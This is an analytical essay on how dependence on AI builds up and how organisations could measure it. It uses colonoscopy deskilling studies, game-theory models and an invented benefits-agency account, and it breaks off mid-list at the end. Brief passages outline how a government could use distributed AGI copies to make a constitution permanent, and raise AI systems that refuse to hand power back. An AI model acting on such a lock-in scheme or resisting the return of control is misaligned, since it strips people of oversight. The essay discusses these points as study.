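Imagine a translation agency that uses one company's AI system. It keeps its glossaries, past translations and instructions in ordinary files, so when the company raises its prices, the agency moves to a competitor within a week. Ten years earlier it employed 30 translators, but now it has three editors, who read a sample of the output and fix whatever sounds wrong. None of them could translate a long contract alone. The agency has almost no supplier lock-in, but if every AI service stopped, it would need years to find and train translators.

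Rules that make it easier to switch suppliers would not help this agency, and they might mislead its managers, who could practise switching every year and believe they had a plan for losing AI altogether. A clinic could instead be locked in to its supplier but hardly depend on AI. Its appointment system might work only with one company's AI and take a year to replace, while its receptionists still know how to book patients by telephone.

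Dependence on a technology can be nearly harmless, as it is with pocket calculators. Most adults would struggle to work out a square root on paper, but they can use any brand of calculator, and a calculator keeps working after its maker goes bankrupt. Anyone can check one calculator against another. Schools still teach written arithmetic, so people could recover much of the skill if they had to.

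An AI service differs in most of these respects. The supplier can change or withdraw it overnight, a mistake in a contract is harder to spot than a wrong sum, and there may be nobody left to teach the skill. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) adds that a calculator only extends a person's own thinking, whereas an AI system that talks also offers reasons for believing and doing things. A user who stops judging those reasons gives up some of their own judgment about what to believe and do.

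### What holds a customer to one supplier

A company that builds an AI model into its daily work may write instructions for it, train custom versions of it and connect other software to it, and may have to redo all of this if it switches suppliers. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to study how this switching cost affects safety. In their model, a supplier sells an AI system to a customer, who can monitor how it behaves. A regulator can fine the supplier for harm only if it has evidence, some of which comes from the customer's monitoring.

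The customer monitors because evidence helps it recover part of any loss. The share it can recover is

δ/(1 + s)

δ is the share the customer could recover if leaving cost nothing, and s is the cost of switching. When s is high, the supplier knows that the customer will not leave. The customer then gains less from evidence, so it monitors less. The supplier is less likely to be fined and spends less on preventing harm. It still produces the documents that customers ask for before they buy, so it looks responsible.

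In a worked example, harm occurs with a probability of 60% if the supplier does nothing to prevent it. With a switching cost of 9, the supplier's precautions reduce this to 37%. With a switching cost of 1, the customer monitors about three times as much and the probability falls to 27%. Adding strong independent audits, which do not depend on the customer, reduces it to zero. Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism. They propose ways to test it but report no measurements.

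If they are right, supplier lock-in hides harm that is already happening. This differs from committed sea-level rise because better monitoring would reveal the harm at once.

Supplier lock-in can also weaken while dependence on AI grows. AI systems that write software make it cheaper for a company to build its own programs instead of renting them. In early 2026 investors feared that this would ruin the software industry, and an index of American software companies fell by about 25% in three months. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, thinks the fear was exaggerated, because running, repairing and changing a program usually account for 60 to 80% of its lifetime cost. But that estimate rests largely on work from around 1980, and AI systems may make repairs cheaper too.

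Klotz mainly argues that when a company builds its own software, it escapes its old supplier and owns the code, but relies on an outside AI service to write and maintain that code. If the company dismisses its programmers, it will be unable to manage without AI. The argument comes from economic theory, and Klotz has not counted how many firms are in this position.

### Values and power that last

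The largest claims about AI lock-in concern whole civilisations. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work that people can. By their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain beforehand, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real chance. They apply this to values in particular, which are locked in worldwide once every powerful actor holds values from a much narrower range than was possible before and is very unlikely to adopt others.

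This definition does not mention how hard it would be to leave. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, explains why that matters. A dictator who could change his country's laws on any day of the next thousand years, but never wants to, fixes its future as firmly as if nobody could change them. Because "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can escape, MacAskill prefers "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have gone another way, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably make the long-run future better or worse. He accepts that no sharp line separates lock-in from weaker forms of path dependence, since "quite uncertain" and "much smaller" have no exact meaning.

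The essay describes how a government that dominated the world could make a constitution permanent:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to pursue its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives that AGI control of the police and the armed forces, or builds every military robot to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. As the AGIs in use learn and change, it reloads the original from time to time and uses it to check that they still follow the constitution.

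Old regimes also changed because rulers died and their children disagreed with them. AI might remove these causes too, by letting rulers live on as digital copies and choose the preferences of the beings that come after them.

The fact that values and governments have always changed does not prove that they always will. MacAskill compares them to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. The comparison gives little reason to expect change to stop, however. His argument assumes that engineers can make an AGI follow a complicated text indefinitely and that no strong rival interferes, and nobody can test either assumption yet. He is not confident that lock-in will occur. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in how good the long-run future turns out to be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI taking control from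 people.

Lock-in, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it, resembles sea-level commitment in one respect, because a choice can fix an outcome long before anyone sees it. MacAskill's example is a contest between the United States and China for world dominance after highly capable AI arrives. The winner might shape the future for a very long time, even if the form of government later changed a good deal. But the definition measures the loss of other possible futures, whereas a sea-level commitment measures an amount of change in metres. Dependence on AI is closer to the sea-level case because researchers can observe skills, staff and output.

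### Doctors who used AI and then worked without it

The best-known evidence that people lose skill by delegating to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma.

In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. From then on, colonoscopies were randomly assigned by date to be done with or without AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared those done without AI in the three months before and after the change. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a Stanford physician's review of the study, reports that the detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval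 for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

The study is valuable because it measured unaided capacity, the work people can do to an acceptable standard without the AI. A hospital that recorded only its results with AI switched on would have missed the change. The study does not establish that AI caused the change, because doctors were not randomly assigned to AI exposure.

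Differences between the patients do not easily explain the result. The share of women fell from 62% before the change to 55% afterwards, and since men are more likely to have adenomas, detection should have risen slightly. Instead, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27% in the raw figures, and by 31% after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for such differences.

Workload is a better candidate for explaining the fall. Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* reports 734 examinations with AI after the change. Adding the 648 without AI gives 1,382 in the later three months, against 795 in the earlier three. If the same doctors did 74% more examinations in the same time, they may have searched less carefully. The study does not report how long they spent withdrawing the camera, when most of the searching takes place, so nobody can check this. Venet Osmani,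 a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

The results with AI switched on are also puzzling. The detection rate in those examinations was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before they had any AI. Yet a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials, which Zhou cites, found that AI raises detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the AI made up only half of the loss. Workload, season or a change in patients may instead have lowered detection both with and without AI. Gaps of about three points between groups this small could also be due to chance.

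Whether the AI appears to help depends on the baseline. The share of patients in whom doctors using AI found adenomas was 2.9 percentage points higher than in examinations without AI after its introduction, but 3.1 points lower than in examinations before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues therefore ask whether earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors who worked without it may already have lost some skill by using it on other days. Zhou considers this hard to judge without knowing which doctors in each trial had used AI before.

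The harm to patients is uncertain too. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. The doctors found cancer in six patients before the change and eight after it, too few cases to show an effect in either direction.

Other research does little to settle the question. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Okumura and colleagues tracked how doctors' detection developed at one hospital where half of the examination rooms had AI from 2021 to 2023, and found no sign that their skill had declined. A commentary on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a reassuring signal.

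The hospital study covered three years, compared with six months for the Polish study. If using AI steadily eroded doctors' skill, the longer study should have been more likely to find a decline. But it was also observational, and a single hospital may train its doctors unusually well. Together, the two studies make it doubtful that AI generally harms detection, but it could still do so when doctors are overworked or get no feedback on their results without AI.

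Neither study found a lag like the sea's. The Polish one measured a loss within three months, and using AI partly masked it. To find a lag, researchers would have to switch the AI off permanently and keep testing the same doctors. If detection kept falling, some of the loss had been committed before the switch-off. If it recovered, they would learn how long reversal takes. With a single measurement after the change, both the committed loss and the reversal time are unknown.

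Two other studies that Zhou cites provide even less evidence of lasting loss. In one, doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when AI marked growths, which could be how attention weakens. In the other, people who used ChatGPT to write essays showed less brain activity than people who wrote without AI. Zhou describes both effects as occurring while people had the tool, so they are evidence of how hard people work with it, but not of how well they would do without it afterwards.

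### Fewer beginners now, fewer experts later

An occupation can also lose capacity because too few people enter it. The home insurer stopped taking trainees and ran short of adjusters only years later. The lag comes from the length of the training, so this explanation holds whether or not skills fade.

Something like the first half of this story may already be visible in American employment data. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find widespread job losses, and because the gap is concentrated among people at the start of their careers, an annual total of jobs could easily hide it.

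A toy calculation shows how slowly such a gap would reach the experienced staff. Suppose the insurer had cut its yearly intake of two trainees by 19% instead of stopping it. If the cut lasted three years, the insurer would eventually lose about one adjuster in 20, which managers might attribute to bad luck. If it lasted ten years, the loss would be about four in 20. The calculation treats the employment gap as a cut in intake, but some young people may enter these occupations a few years later, in which case the loss would be temporary.

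Remote work could instead explain why firms hire fewer beginners in jobs exposed to AI. People can do many of the most exposed jobs from home, and firms whose experienced staff work from home may hire fewer beginners because it is hard to teach them from a distance. The future shortage of experts would be the same, but AI would not be the cause, and giving up AI would not bring the beginners back. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing jobs that are equally easy to do from home but differ in how much of the work AI can do. If the hiring gap still widened with AI exposure among these jobs, remote work could not be the whole explanation.

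The same gap could appear if firms stop training people for work they expect machines to take over, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Even an employer that had never used AI could then commit itself to a shortage of trained workers. The stopping assumption would therefore have to cover what people believe about AI as well as what they have delegated to it.

The employment gap is the evidence on delegation that comes closest to showing a lag. Economists can already count the missing beginners, a realised change, but the missing experts are still to come. How many experts will be missing depends on how long training takes, which is well known in occupations such as medicine, and on whether employers could recruit experienced people elsewhere.

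### Work rebuilt around the machine

Software development shows how thoroughly a firm can rebuild its work around AI. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) contrasts two ways of writing software. In the older way, people specify, design, code and test a program, and each step leaves a document that someone has approved. With AI agents, which plan and carry out work in many steps, the description of the program becomes an instruction to the agents. They make a plan from it, write the code, run the tests and use the results to decide what to do next. Many of the plans, notes and drafts exist only briefly before the agents overwrite them.

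A team that wanted to return to the older way of writing software would need engineers who understood the code well enough to change it by hand. It would also need records of why the software is built as it is, some of which might never have existed in usable form. Schieferdecker argues that new path dependencies arise as AI systems increasingly shape how software is produced, and that control over those systems becomes strategically important, particularly for Germany and Europe. The argument is about dependence, and Schieferdecker does not measure how long a team would take to go back. That dependence could also involve a lag if engineers who remember the older software retire one by one.

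Dismissals look different in the statistics because headcount drops at once, while the possibility of reversing them shrinks more slowly. The translation agency dismissed 27 of its 30 translators. Suppose that each year a fifth of those still available retire or settle into other work for good. The agency could rehire about 22 of them after one year, 14 after three years and nine after five. Its headcount stays at three, with no further dismissals, but the time needed to restore its old capacity keeps growing. The rate is made up, but some such loss is certain, because people do not wait indefinitely for a former employer to call.

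### When everyone else delegates

Managers who see these risks may still delegate decisions to AI because their competitors have. Hila's paper analyses this pressure. Some users work through the AI's reasoning again themselves, while others accept whatever the system produces. People shift between these habits depending on how much they trust the system, how often they notice errors and how much effort checking takes. Those who mainly want to produce a lot tend to drift towards accepting everything, because fluent writing makes errors hard to notice and checking takes time.

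Hila then uses the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of conflicts between individual and common interest, to consider what happens when many people choose whether to check AI output. If every firm checks, work is reliable and everyone does fairly well. A single firm that stops checking does better still, because it works faster and benefits from the reliability of everyone else's work. The last firm still checking does worst. Each firm therefore gains by accepting AI output unchecked, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if all had checked. Hila calls this result delegation lock-in. Careful users join in because they would otherwise fall behind.

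To express this, Hila adapts an equation that Brian Arthur devised for technologies with increasing returns:

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

U is one user's benefit from delegating, and n is the number of users who delegate. P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and r is the gain each user gets from every other user who works the same way. In Arthur's version, quality does not depend on n. Hila lets it vary with n. It may rise at first, but Hila expects it to fall once delegation passes some threshold, because undetected errors spread from one user's work to another's and people lose the ability to judge what they receive.

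Each additional user who delegates raises everyone's benefit by r and lowers it by the drop in quality divided by C. As long as r is larger, delegating keeps becoming more attractive, even as the work gets steadily worse.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can trap an industry. Each of a hundred accounting firms either delegates work to AI or checks everything by hand. Delegated work starts at a quality of 80, loses 0.4 points for each firm that delegates, and takes 2 units of effort. Checked work has a quality of 90 and takes 3 units. Each firm also gains 0.3 points from every other firm that works the same way, because they share methods and staff.

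| Firms that delegate | Quality of delegated work | Benefit to a firm that delegates | Benefit to a firm that checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76 | 41 | 57 |
| 50 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| 90 | 44 | 49 | 33 |

While fewer than 50 firms delegate, checking gives a firm a larger benefit than delegating, so the delegating firms have reason to return to it. Once more than 50 delegate, the others do too. When all 100 delegate, each gets a benefit of 50, less than the 60 each had when everyone checked, and the quality of delegated work has fallen from 80 to 40. No firm would gain by going back alone, because a lone checker would get only about 30.

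The example also exposes a gap in Hila's argument. The equation describes only the users who delegate, so the example has to assume something about those who check. Under the assumption made here, the industry faces a tipping point rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which delegating would pay better even for the first firm to try it. If there is a tipping point, a temporary rule that gets more than half of the firms to check would be enough to prevent the outcome, because the rest would follow and the rule could then lapse, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma firms would go back to delegating as soon as the rule ended. Hila describes both patterns without separating them.

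Hila does not claim that lock-in is inevitable. A minority of careful users may keep checking, particularly if colleagues talk openly about how they use AI. Employers and regulators may also require people to disclose AI use, keep records of sources and submit to audits. Lock-in may also break down by itself if errors multiply until buyers cannot tell good work from bad.

The model uses no data. Its equation has no time variable, so quality depends on how many people delegate today and falls as soon as they start. If the ability to judge AI output takes years to fade, as Hila's worry about lost skill would imply, then today's quality is better than what today's level of delegation will eventually produce. In the example, the number of firms delegating could pass 50 while delegated work still looked nearly as good as at the start, and the industry would find out only later how much decline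 it had committed itself to. Nobody has measured how long that delay would be.

### When the AI goes away

When people unexpectedly lose access to an AI system, the event is a natural test of how reversible delegation is. Its usefulness as a test depends on what they lose and for how long.

An AI outage of a few hours shows which tasks stop completely and which ones people can carry on, so it can reveal strong dependence. But it reveals little about how long reversal would take, because almost everyone waits for the service to return instead of hiring or retraining.

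Losing a supplier permanently is more informative. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (28 August 2026), OpenAI said that it intends to end access to its AI models for Cursor, a programming tool, and proposed a cut-off on 12 November. In early October that date is still ahead, so nobody knows yet how long Cursor and its users will take to replace the models. They could need much more or much less time than the 11 weeks' notice that OpenAI offered.

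Even after the cut-off, the case will mainly test supplier lock-in, because a programmer who moves to another company's model still writes code with AI. If the move takes two days, that shows switching is quick, but not how well the programmer would manage without AI. The same applies when a company suspends one of its models and customers fall back on an older one. As long as a substitute is available, people use it, so these cases don't measure dependence on AI itself.

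The Polish centres came closer to testing that dependence. On days randomly assigned to go without AI, doctors continued examinations unaided. They resumed unaided work immediately, but did it less well than before, if the measured fall is real. Replacement time alone would not have shown any such decline.

Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford tried a similar system for three months and chose not to continue with it, although the question is still under discussion there. The unit found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with the system and 41.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Stopping left the unit with nothing to replace, because the AI had not measurably improved its doctors' results. The trial was short, and doctors who already found adenomas in about four out of ten patients may have had less to gain from AI than others.

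Testing dependence on AI in general would require every substitute system to be unavailable for long enough that people had to rebuild their own way of working. Firms have strong reasons to end such a situation as fast as they can. The translation agency would sign a contract with any supplier that still had a working system before it tried to find 27 translators.

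## How a commitment account for AI delegation could be built

An organisation can estimate its dependence on AI without waiting for AI services to fail by measuring how many of its people could do the work alone today, how fast that number is falling and how long it takes to train new people. From these it can calculate its delegation commitment, which is the further loss of unaided capacity that past delegation has already locked in. Like a figure for committed sea-level rise, a delegation commitment needs a quantity to track, a driver, a stopping assumption, a time horizon and a range with a stated level of confidence. Because unaided capacity is far easier to restore than an ice sheet, the account should also include the time and cost of restoring it.

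In an invented example, a public agency has 100 officers who can decide disability benefit claims without AI. In year 0 it hands the claims to an AI system, stops hiring and closes its training programme, even for the people already on it. From then on, 10% of the remaining officers leave each year. If the agency lost the AI, it would need 60 officers to decide the urgent claims.

Training an officer takes four years. Trainees need close supervision in their first year, so the agency can start only one trainee a year for every four serving officers. In year 3 it has 73 officers, 13 more than it needs, and its managers see no problem.

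### Deciding what to count

Tide gauges and satellites measure sea level in millimetres everywhere. Unaided capacity has no such unit, so the agency first has to decide which claims could not wait, how good a decision has to be, and how soon after losing the AI its officers would have to take over. It can then estimate

unaided capacity = officers × share who still meet the standard × claims per officer

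Suppose each officer decides 10 claims a month and 600 claims a month are urgent. If all 73 officers still meet the standard, they can decide 730. If a fifth of them no longer do, the rest can decide only 584. The agency is then already short in year 3, although the payroll shows 13 officers to spare.

The agency can find that share only by testing its officers with the AI switched off. It could give a random sample of officers past claims to decide, and ask examiners who have not seen the AI's answers to mark their decisions. It would have to run this test both before and after it delegates. The Polish colonoscopy study could detect a fall only because the researchers had results from before doctors began using the AI.

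The driver is delegation, which the agency could record as the share of claims that no officer works through independently. The loss can continue even if that share stays constant, just as the sea keeps rising after the temperature levels off. The AI decides the same share of claims in year 6 as in year 1, but the number of officers falls from 90 to 53 over those five years.

### Two ways to define "stop"

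Stopping delegation could mean at least two things. The managers could leave the AI with the claims it already has, give it no others, and keep hiring frozen. Or they could rebuild at once by restarting the training programme and taking on as many trainees as the officers can supervise. The table shows the number of qualified officers under each assumption if the managers choose in year 3. The right-hand column assumes that they take the largest possible intake every year from then on.

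| Year | Delegate nothing more | Rebuild at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73 | 73 |
| 4 | 66 | 66 |
| 5 | 59 | 59 |
| 6 | 53 | 53 |
| 7 | 48 | 66 |
| 8 | 43 | 75 |
| 10 | 35 | 87 |

The realised change in year 3 is a loss of 27 officers. If the agency delegates nothing more, it drops below 60 officers in year 5 and stays below. If it starts training 18 people in year 3, it is still short in years 5 and 6, because nobody can qualify before year 7. In year 7, the 18 new officers bring the total from 48 to 66.

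Assuming that no further work is delegated to AI resembles the IPCC's constant composition commitment, because the driver stays at its current level. It is the more useful assumption for warning managers who think that caution about new uses of AI is enough. But it overstates what is unavoidable, since the managers could reopen the training programme at any time.

The figure that assumes rebuilding at once is the smallest loss the agency can still achieve, so it is closer to the ordinary meaning of "committed". Like the IPCC's feasible scenario commitment, it depends on a judgment of what is achievable, and a manager who wants the number to look small can assume a faster course or a larger intake. If the agency publishes both figures, readers can see how much of the future loss depends on what its managers do next. The two figures are identical in year 6 and differ by 52 officers by year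 10.

Switching the AI off would be a poor stopping assumption for this agency. It would immediately show how much the officers can do without it, but they would keep leaving at the same rate, and it would not bring back those who had already left.

### How late is too late

The agency also has to choose a horizon. If it reported only year 10, its account under the rebuilding assumption would show 87 officers and no shortage, and would omit the two earlier years when the agency could not manage without the AI. For a loss that can be reversed, the account should report the lowest point, how long the shortage lasts and when it ends.

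How long the shortage lasts depends on when the agency restarts training.

| Training restarts in year | First intake | Lowest number of officers | Years below 60 | Back to 60 in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 66 | 0 | never below |
| 2 | 20 | 59 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 | 53 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 48 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 14 | 43 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 13 | 39 | 8 | 13 |

To avoid a shortage, the agency must act by year 1, when it has 90 officers, 50% more than it needs. The shortage becomes visible only in year 5. A manager who waits until then acts four years too late, and the agency cannot do without the AI for the next five years.

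Each year of waiting makes reversal slower, because the officers who leave are also the teachers, and with fewer teachers the agency can start fewer trainees. Reversal time, counted from the decision until the agency has 60 officers again, is four years if it restarts in year 3 and seven if it restarts in year 6. Borrowing instructors from elsewhere would ease the shortage of teachers.

A formula gives the last safe date directly. If N officers serve at the start, a fraction a of them leaves each year, the agency needs R, and training takes T years, then

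last safe date = ln(R/N) / ln(1 − a) − T

The first term is the time until the number of officers falls to R. For the agency it is 4.85 years, and subtracting four years of training leaves about ten months. A restart in year 1 would leave the agency one officer short for less than two months, which a yearly count does not show.

The result depends heavily on how fast officers leave. If 8% left each year, the last safe date would be a little over two years after the handover. At 12% it would be the day of the handover. At 15% the formula gives a negative number, which means the agency would have committed itself to a shortage on the day it closed the training programme, while it still had all 100 officers.

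### The cost of going back

The agency can estimate the cost of reversal the same way it estimates the time. If a trainee costs $50,000 a year, the first 18 trainees cost $3.6 million over four years. Even if it had never delegated, the agency would have paid part of this to train replacements for staff who left, so the reversal cost is only the amount above that.

Supervision takes time as well as money. If each first-year trainee takes up a quarter of an officer's week, the 13 who start in year 6 occupy about three officers, so the 53 officers serving then can do the work of 50. Training therefore widens the gap slightly before closing it.

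### What the payroll does not show

*The Comfort Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a small model of how the skill of the officers who stay might fade. A person delegates a fraction d of a skill each day and deliberately practises a fraction g. With 3% delegated and 1% practised, ability settles at about 25% of its peak, and doubling the practice still leaves it below half. One rule that gives these results is

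tomorrow's skill = S − dS + g(1 − S)

S is today's skill as a share of its peak. S stops changing when the daily loss equals the daily gain, which happens at S = g/(g + d). This level is 25% for the first pair of numbers and 40% when practice doubles.

With this rule, the person's skill falls halfway to its final level in 17 days and to 27% of its peak after three months. If delegation then stopped and practice stayed at 1%, the skill would start to recover the same day but would take over six months to get back to 90%. So the person loses the skill faster than they regain it. Under this model, a person has a commitment only if they keep delegating at the same rate, whereas the agency has one even if it starts to rebuild immediately.

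These rates are not suitable for a real account. They imply that half of a clerk's eventual loss of skill happens in 17 days, which does not match anyone in the colonoscopy studies. The essay also describes its model as deliberately simplified and claims more certainty about the direction of the trend than about its speed. The ratio of practice to delegation determines the final level of skill, and the size of the two rates determines how fast the skill reaches that level. With 0.3% delegated and 0.1% practised, the skill also ends at 25%, but it takes about six months to get halfway. An agency that had tested its officers for only a few weeks could not tell the two cases apart, which is the same difficulty as inferring the sea's response time from a short record.

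### Stating how sure the agency is

Following the IPCC's guidance, the agency should state its confidence in the number of officers and in their skill separately.

The number of officers is easier to estimate, because personnel records show how many people leave. The agency could repeat the calculation with leaving rates between 8% and 12% from year 3 onwards. Under the rebuilding assumption, the number of officers is then lowest in year 6, at between 50 and 57. At the 8% rate, the agency has fewer than 60 officers only in that year. Trainees may also drop out. If a third of the first 18 did, the agency would fall just short of 60 in year 7 and recover a year later.

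Skill is harder to account for, and the few studies of doctors have mixed results. Under the IPCC's guidance, the agency should therefore report what its own tests found and not project further loss. The untested part could matter more than everything else in the account, as Antarctica does in sea-level projections. If a fifth of the officers no longer met the standard, the lowest point in year 6 would be equivalent to 43 officers instead of 53.

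The agency could publish a statement like this in year 3. Its unaided capacity has fallen from 100 officers to 73. If it restarts training now, the number will fall to about 53 in year 6 (range 50 to 57) and rise above the required 60 again in year 7. If it delegates no more work but does not restart training, the number will be about 35 in year 10. The agency has high confidence that it cannot finish training anyone before year 7, medium confidence in the leaving rate, and no estimate of lost skill until it tests its officers.

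### Counting who decides

The nearest published work on measuring the loss is *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Moon and Boudreaux note that several theories predict a threshold beyond which people could not reclaim their power to decide, but that there is no widely accepted metric for how close they are to it. Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions.

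It starts from decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a matter if all their members agree. Suppose the benefits agency has an appeals board of five people who vote by majority. Any three of them are decisive, so there are ten decisive trios. Each trio is a minimal coalition, because it could no longer settle the matter if one member left. If the agency replaces two board members with AI systems, only one of the ten trios is all people. Six have two people and one AI system, and three have one person and two AI systems.

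Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They write that people can lose influence when organisations remove them from decisions, give AI systems a vote, or let AI systems choose which options people see. An AI that selected which appeals the appeals board hears could have great influence without a vote, so counting only the votes would miss its influence.

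The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux treat this as the point of irreversibility and suggest monitoring how far a group is from it. Taken literally, the description also fits rule by an absolute monarch, so the measure means little unless it also records whether the coalition's members are people or machines.

At the benefits agency, the AI decides the same claims in year 6 as in year 1, so the coalitions do not change, but the agency loses 37 officers who could have taken the claims back. A count of coalitions therefore differs from a commitment. It measures how much power people have handed over, and can show a rapid shift towards AI well before anyone loses a skill, but it does not show whether people could resume the work.

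Moon and Boudreaux seem aware of this, because they separately advise organisations to benchmark their "reversibility capacity", or ability to restore human decision-making. They say this depends on keeping expertise, institutional knowledge and the means for people to deliberate. They also want minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. A delegation commitment would be one way to quantify the benchmark, and the 60 officers are one such minimum.

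In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux suggests watching simpler trends, such as how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI handles one task or many. These are easy to collect but can be ambiguous. If the agency's officers overrode the AI in 8% of claims last year and 2% this year, the AI may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking. The agency could tell which by planting a few wrong recommendations and counting how many the officers catch.

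Boudreaux also gives three reasons why people might be unable to regain control. AI systems that held power would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the skills, and removing AI from every decision would be costly and complex. A delegation commitment accounts for lost skills in its reversal time and for the difficulty of removing AI in its reversal cost. It does not account for AI systems that refuse to give power back, because both stopping assumptions apply only if the managers can still decide to stop. If they could not, the organisation's problem would be far worse than its account showed.

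RAND is developing what Boudreaux calls agency audits, which would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making before organisations adopt it. *HumanAgencyBench*, by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), tests the AI models themselves. It uses language models to write and check simulated user requests, and then to grade an AI assistant's replies on six dimensions of support for human agency. A model could do well on such a test and still leave the agency that uses it unable to work without it, because explaining every decision carefully does not replace an officer who retires.

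### Plans for leaving a supplier

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to prepare for the loss of information and communications technology (ICT) they depend on. An AI model that a bank rents over the internet would normally count as an ICT service.

Under DORA, a financial firm must have an exit strategy for every ICT service that supports a critical or important function. It must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its customers. It must write exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. It must also identify alternatives so that it can move the service to another supplier or bring it back in-house. Before signing a contract, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace.

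The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, gives more detail in its guide to outsourcing cloud services (computing that firms rent over the internet). The guide recommends that each exit plan list the main milestones, the tasks and skills needed, and a rough estimate of time and cost. Banks should walk through the tasks to make sure their staff can do them, periodically test the most critical steps, and have someone who did not write the plan check whether it would work. They should also prepare for an extreme case in which some or all of their cloud services, even from several suppliers, become unavailable. When the ECB published the guide in July 2025, it said the recommendations were not binding.

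A plan like this is the closest existing thing to a commitment account, because it contains a reversal time, a reversal cost and a check of people's skills. The ECB also wants the contract's transition period to match the time needed to leave. In year 3 the benefits agency needs four years to get back to 60 officers, so to meet that standard it would have to persuade its AI supplier to keep the service running for four years after notice. By comparison, OpenAI proposed 11 weeks for Cursor.

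But exit plans mainly address supplier lock-in. A bank satisfies DORA if it can move its AI service to another supplier, even if it could not do the work without AI. The ECB asks about the skills needed to move data and software, and a bank could have excellent engineers for that but no loan officer who can assess a business without the AI. The yearly tests that DORA requires also cover ICT systems, not the people who used to work without them.

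Supervisors have nevertheless collected a rough measure of reversibility from many organisations at once. The large banks that the ECB supervises report which of their outsourced services they could replace and which they could take back in-house. According to an ECB newsletter, 82% of their critical external outsourcing, measured by budget, is difficult or impossible to move to another provider, up from 80%. Of that 82%, 95% is also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house, so banks could neither easily move nor easily take back about 78% of the total.

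The ECB's figure covers all outsourcing, so it does not show how much depends on AI. Banks supply the data themselves, and "difficult" may mean six months to one bank and three years to another. The figure would be more useful if banks instead reported the time and cost from their exit plans. It also describes only the present. A bank that could take a service back today, because the people who once ran it still work there, may be unable to do so in five years.

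### Practising without the machine

Drills test people directly. Airline pilots practise in simulators for autopilot failures, and power grid operators can rehearse running their equipment by hand. The benefits agency could similarly switch off the AI for a random group of officers for one week every three months. The officers would decide real claims unaided, and examiners would check their decisions before claimants received them.

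A drill measures the share of officers who still meet the standard and how many claims each can decide, neither of which is in the personnel records. It also gives the officers some practice, so more frequent drills should reduce skill loss. The results could be misleadingly good if the agency chose its best people, announced the date long in advance, or selected easy claims. A week is also too short to show whether officers could keep up the pace for months.

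Even an honest drill in year 3 would reassure the managers, because it tests only current officers. If all 73 passed, the agency would have 13 more than it needs that day, but it would already be too late to avoid the shortage in year 5. The table shows what the managers would learn in year 3 from each approach.

| Approach | What it counts | What the agency would learn in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition measures (Moon and Boudreaux) | Who can settle a decision now | Nothing has changed since the handover |
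| Exit plan of the kind DORA requires | Time and cost of leaving a supplier | No problem, if another supplier can take over |
| Drill with the AI switched off | What the present staff can do alone | No problem, if the 73 officers pass |
| Delegation commitment | The lowest future capacity and when it recovers | A shortage in years 5 and 6, even if training restarts now |

The approaches work best together. A delegation commitment based only on the number of officers leaves out any loss of skill, which a drill can detect. Exit plans can supply the cost of moving data and records. The coalition measures can show which decisions to examine first, since the agency has little reason to test officers on claims they still decide themselves.

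### The records an organisation would need

For its account the benefits agency would need:

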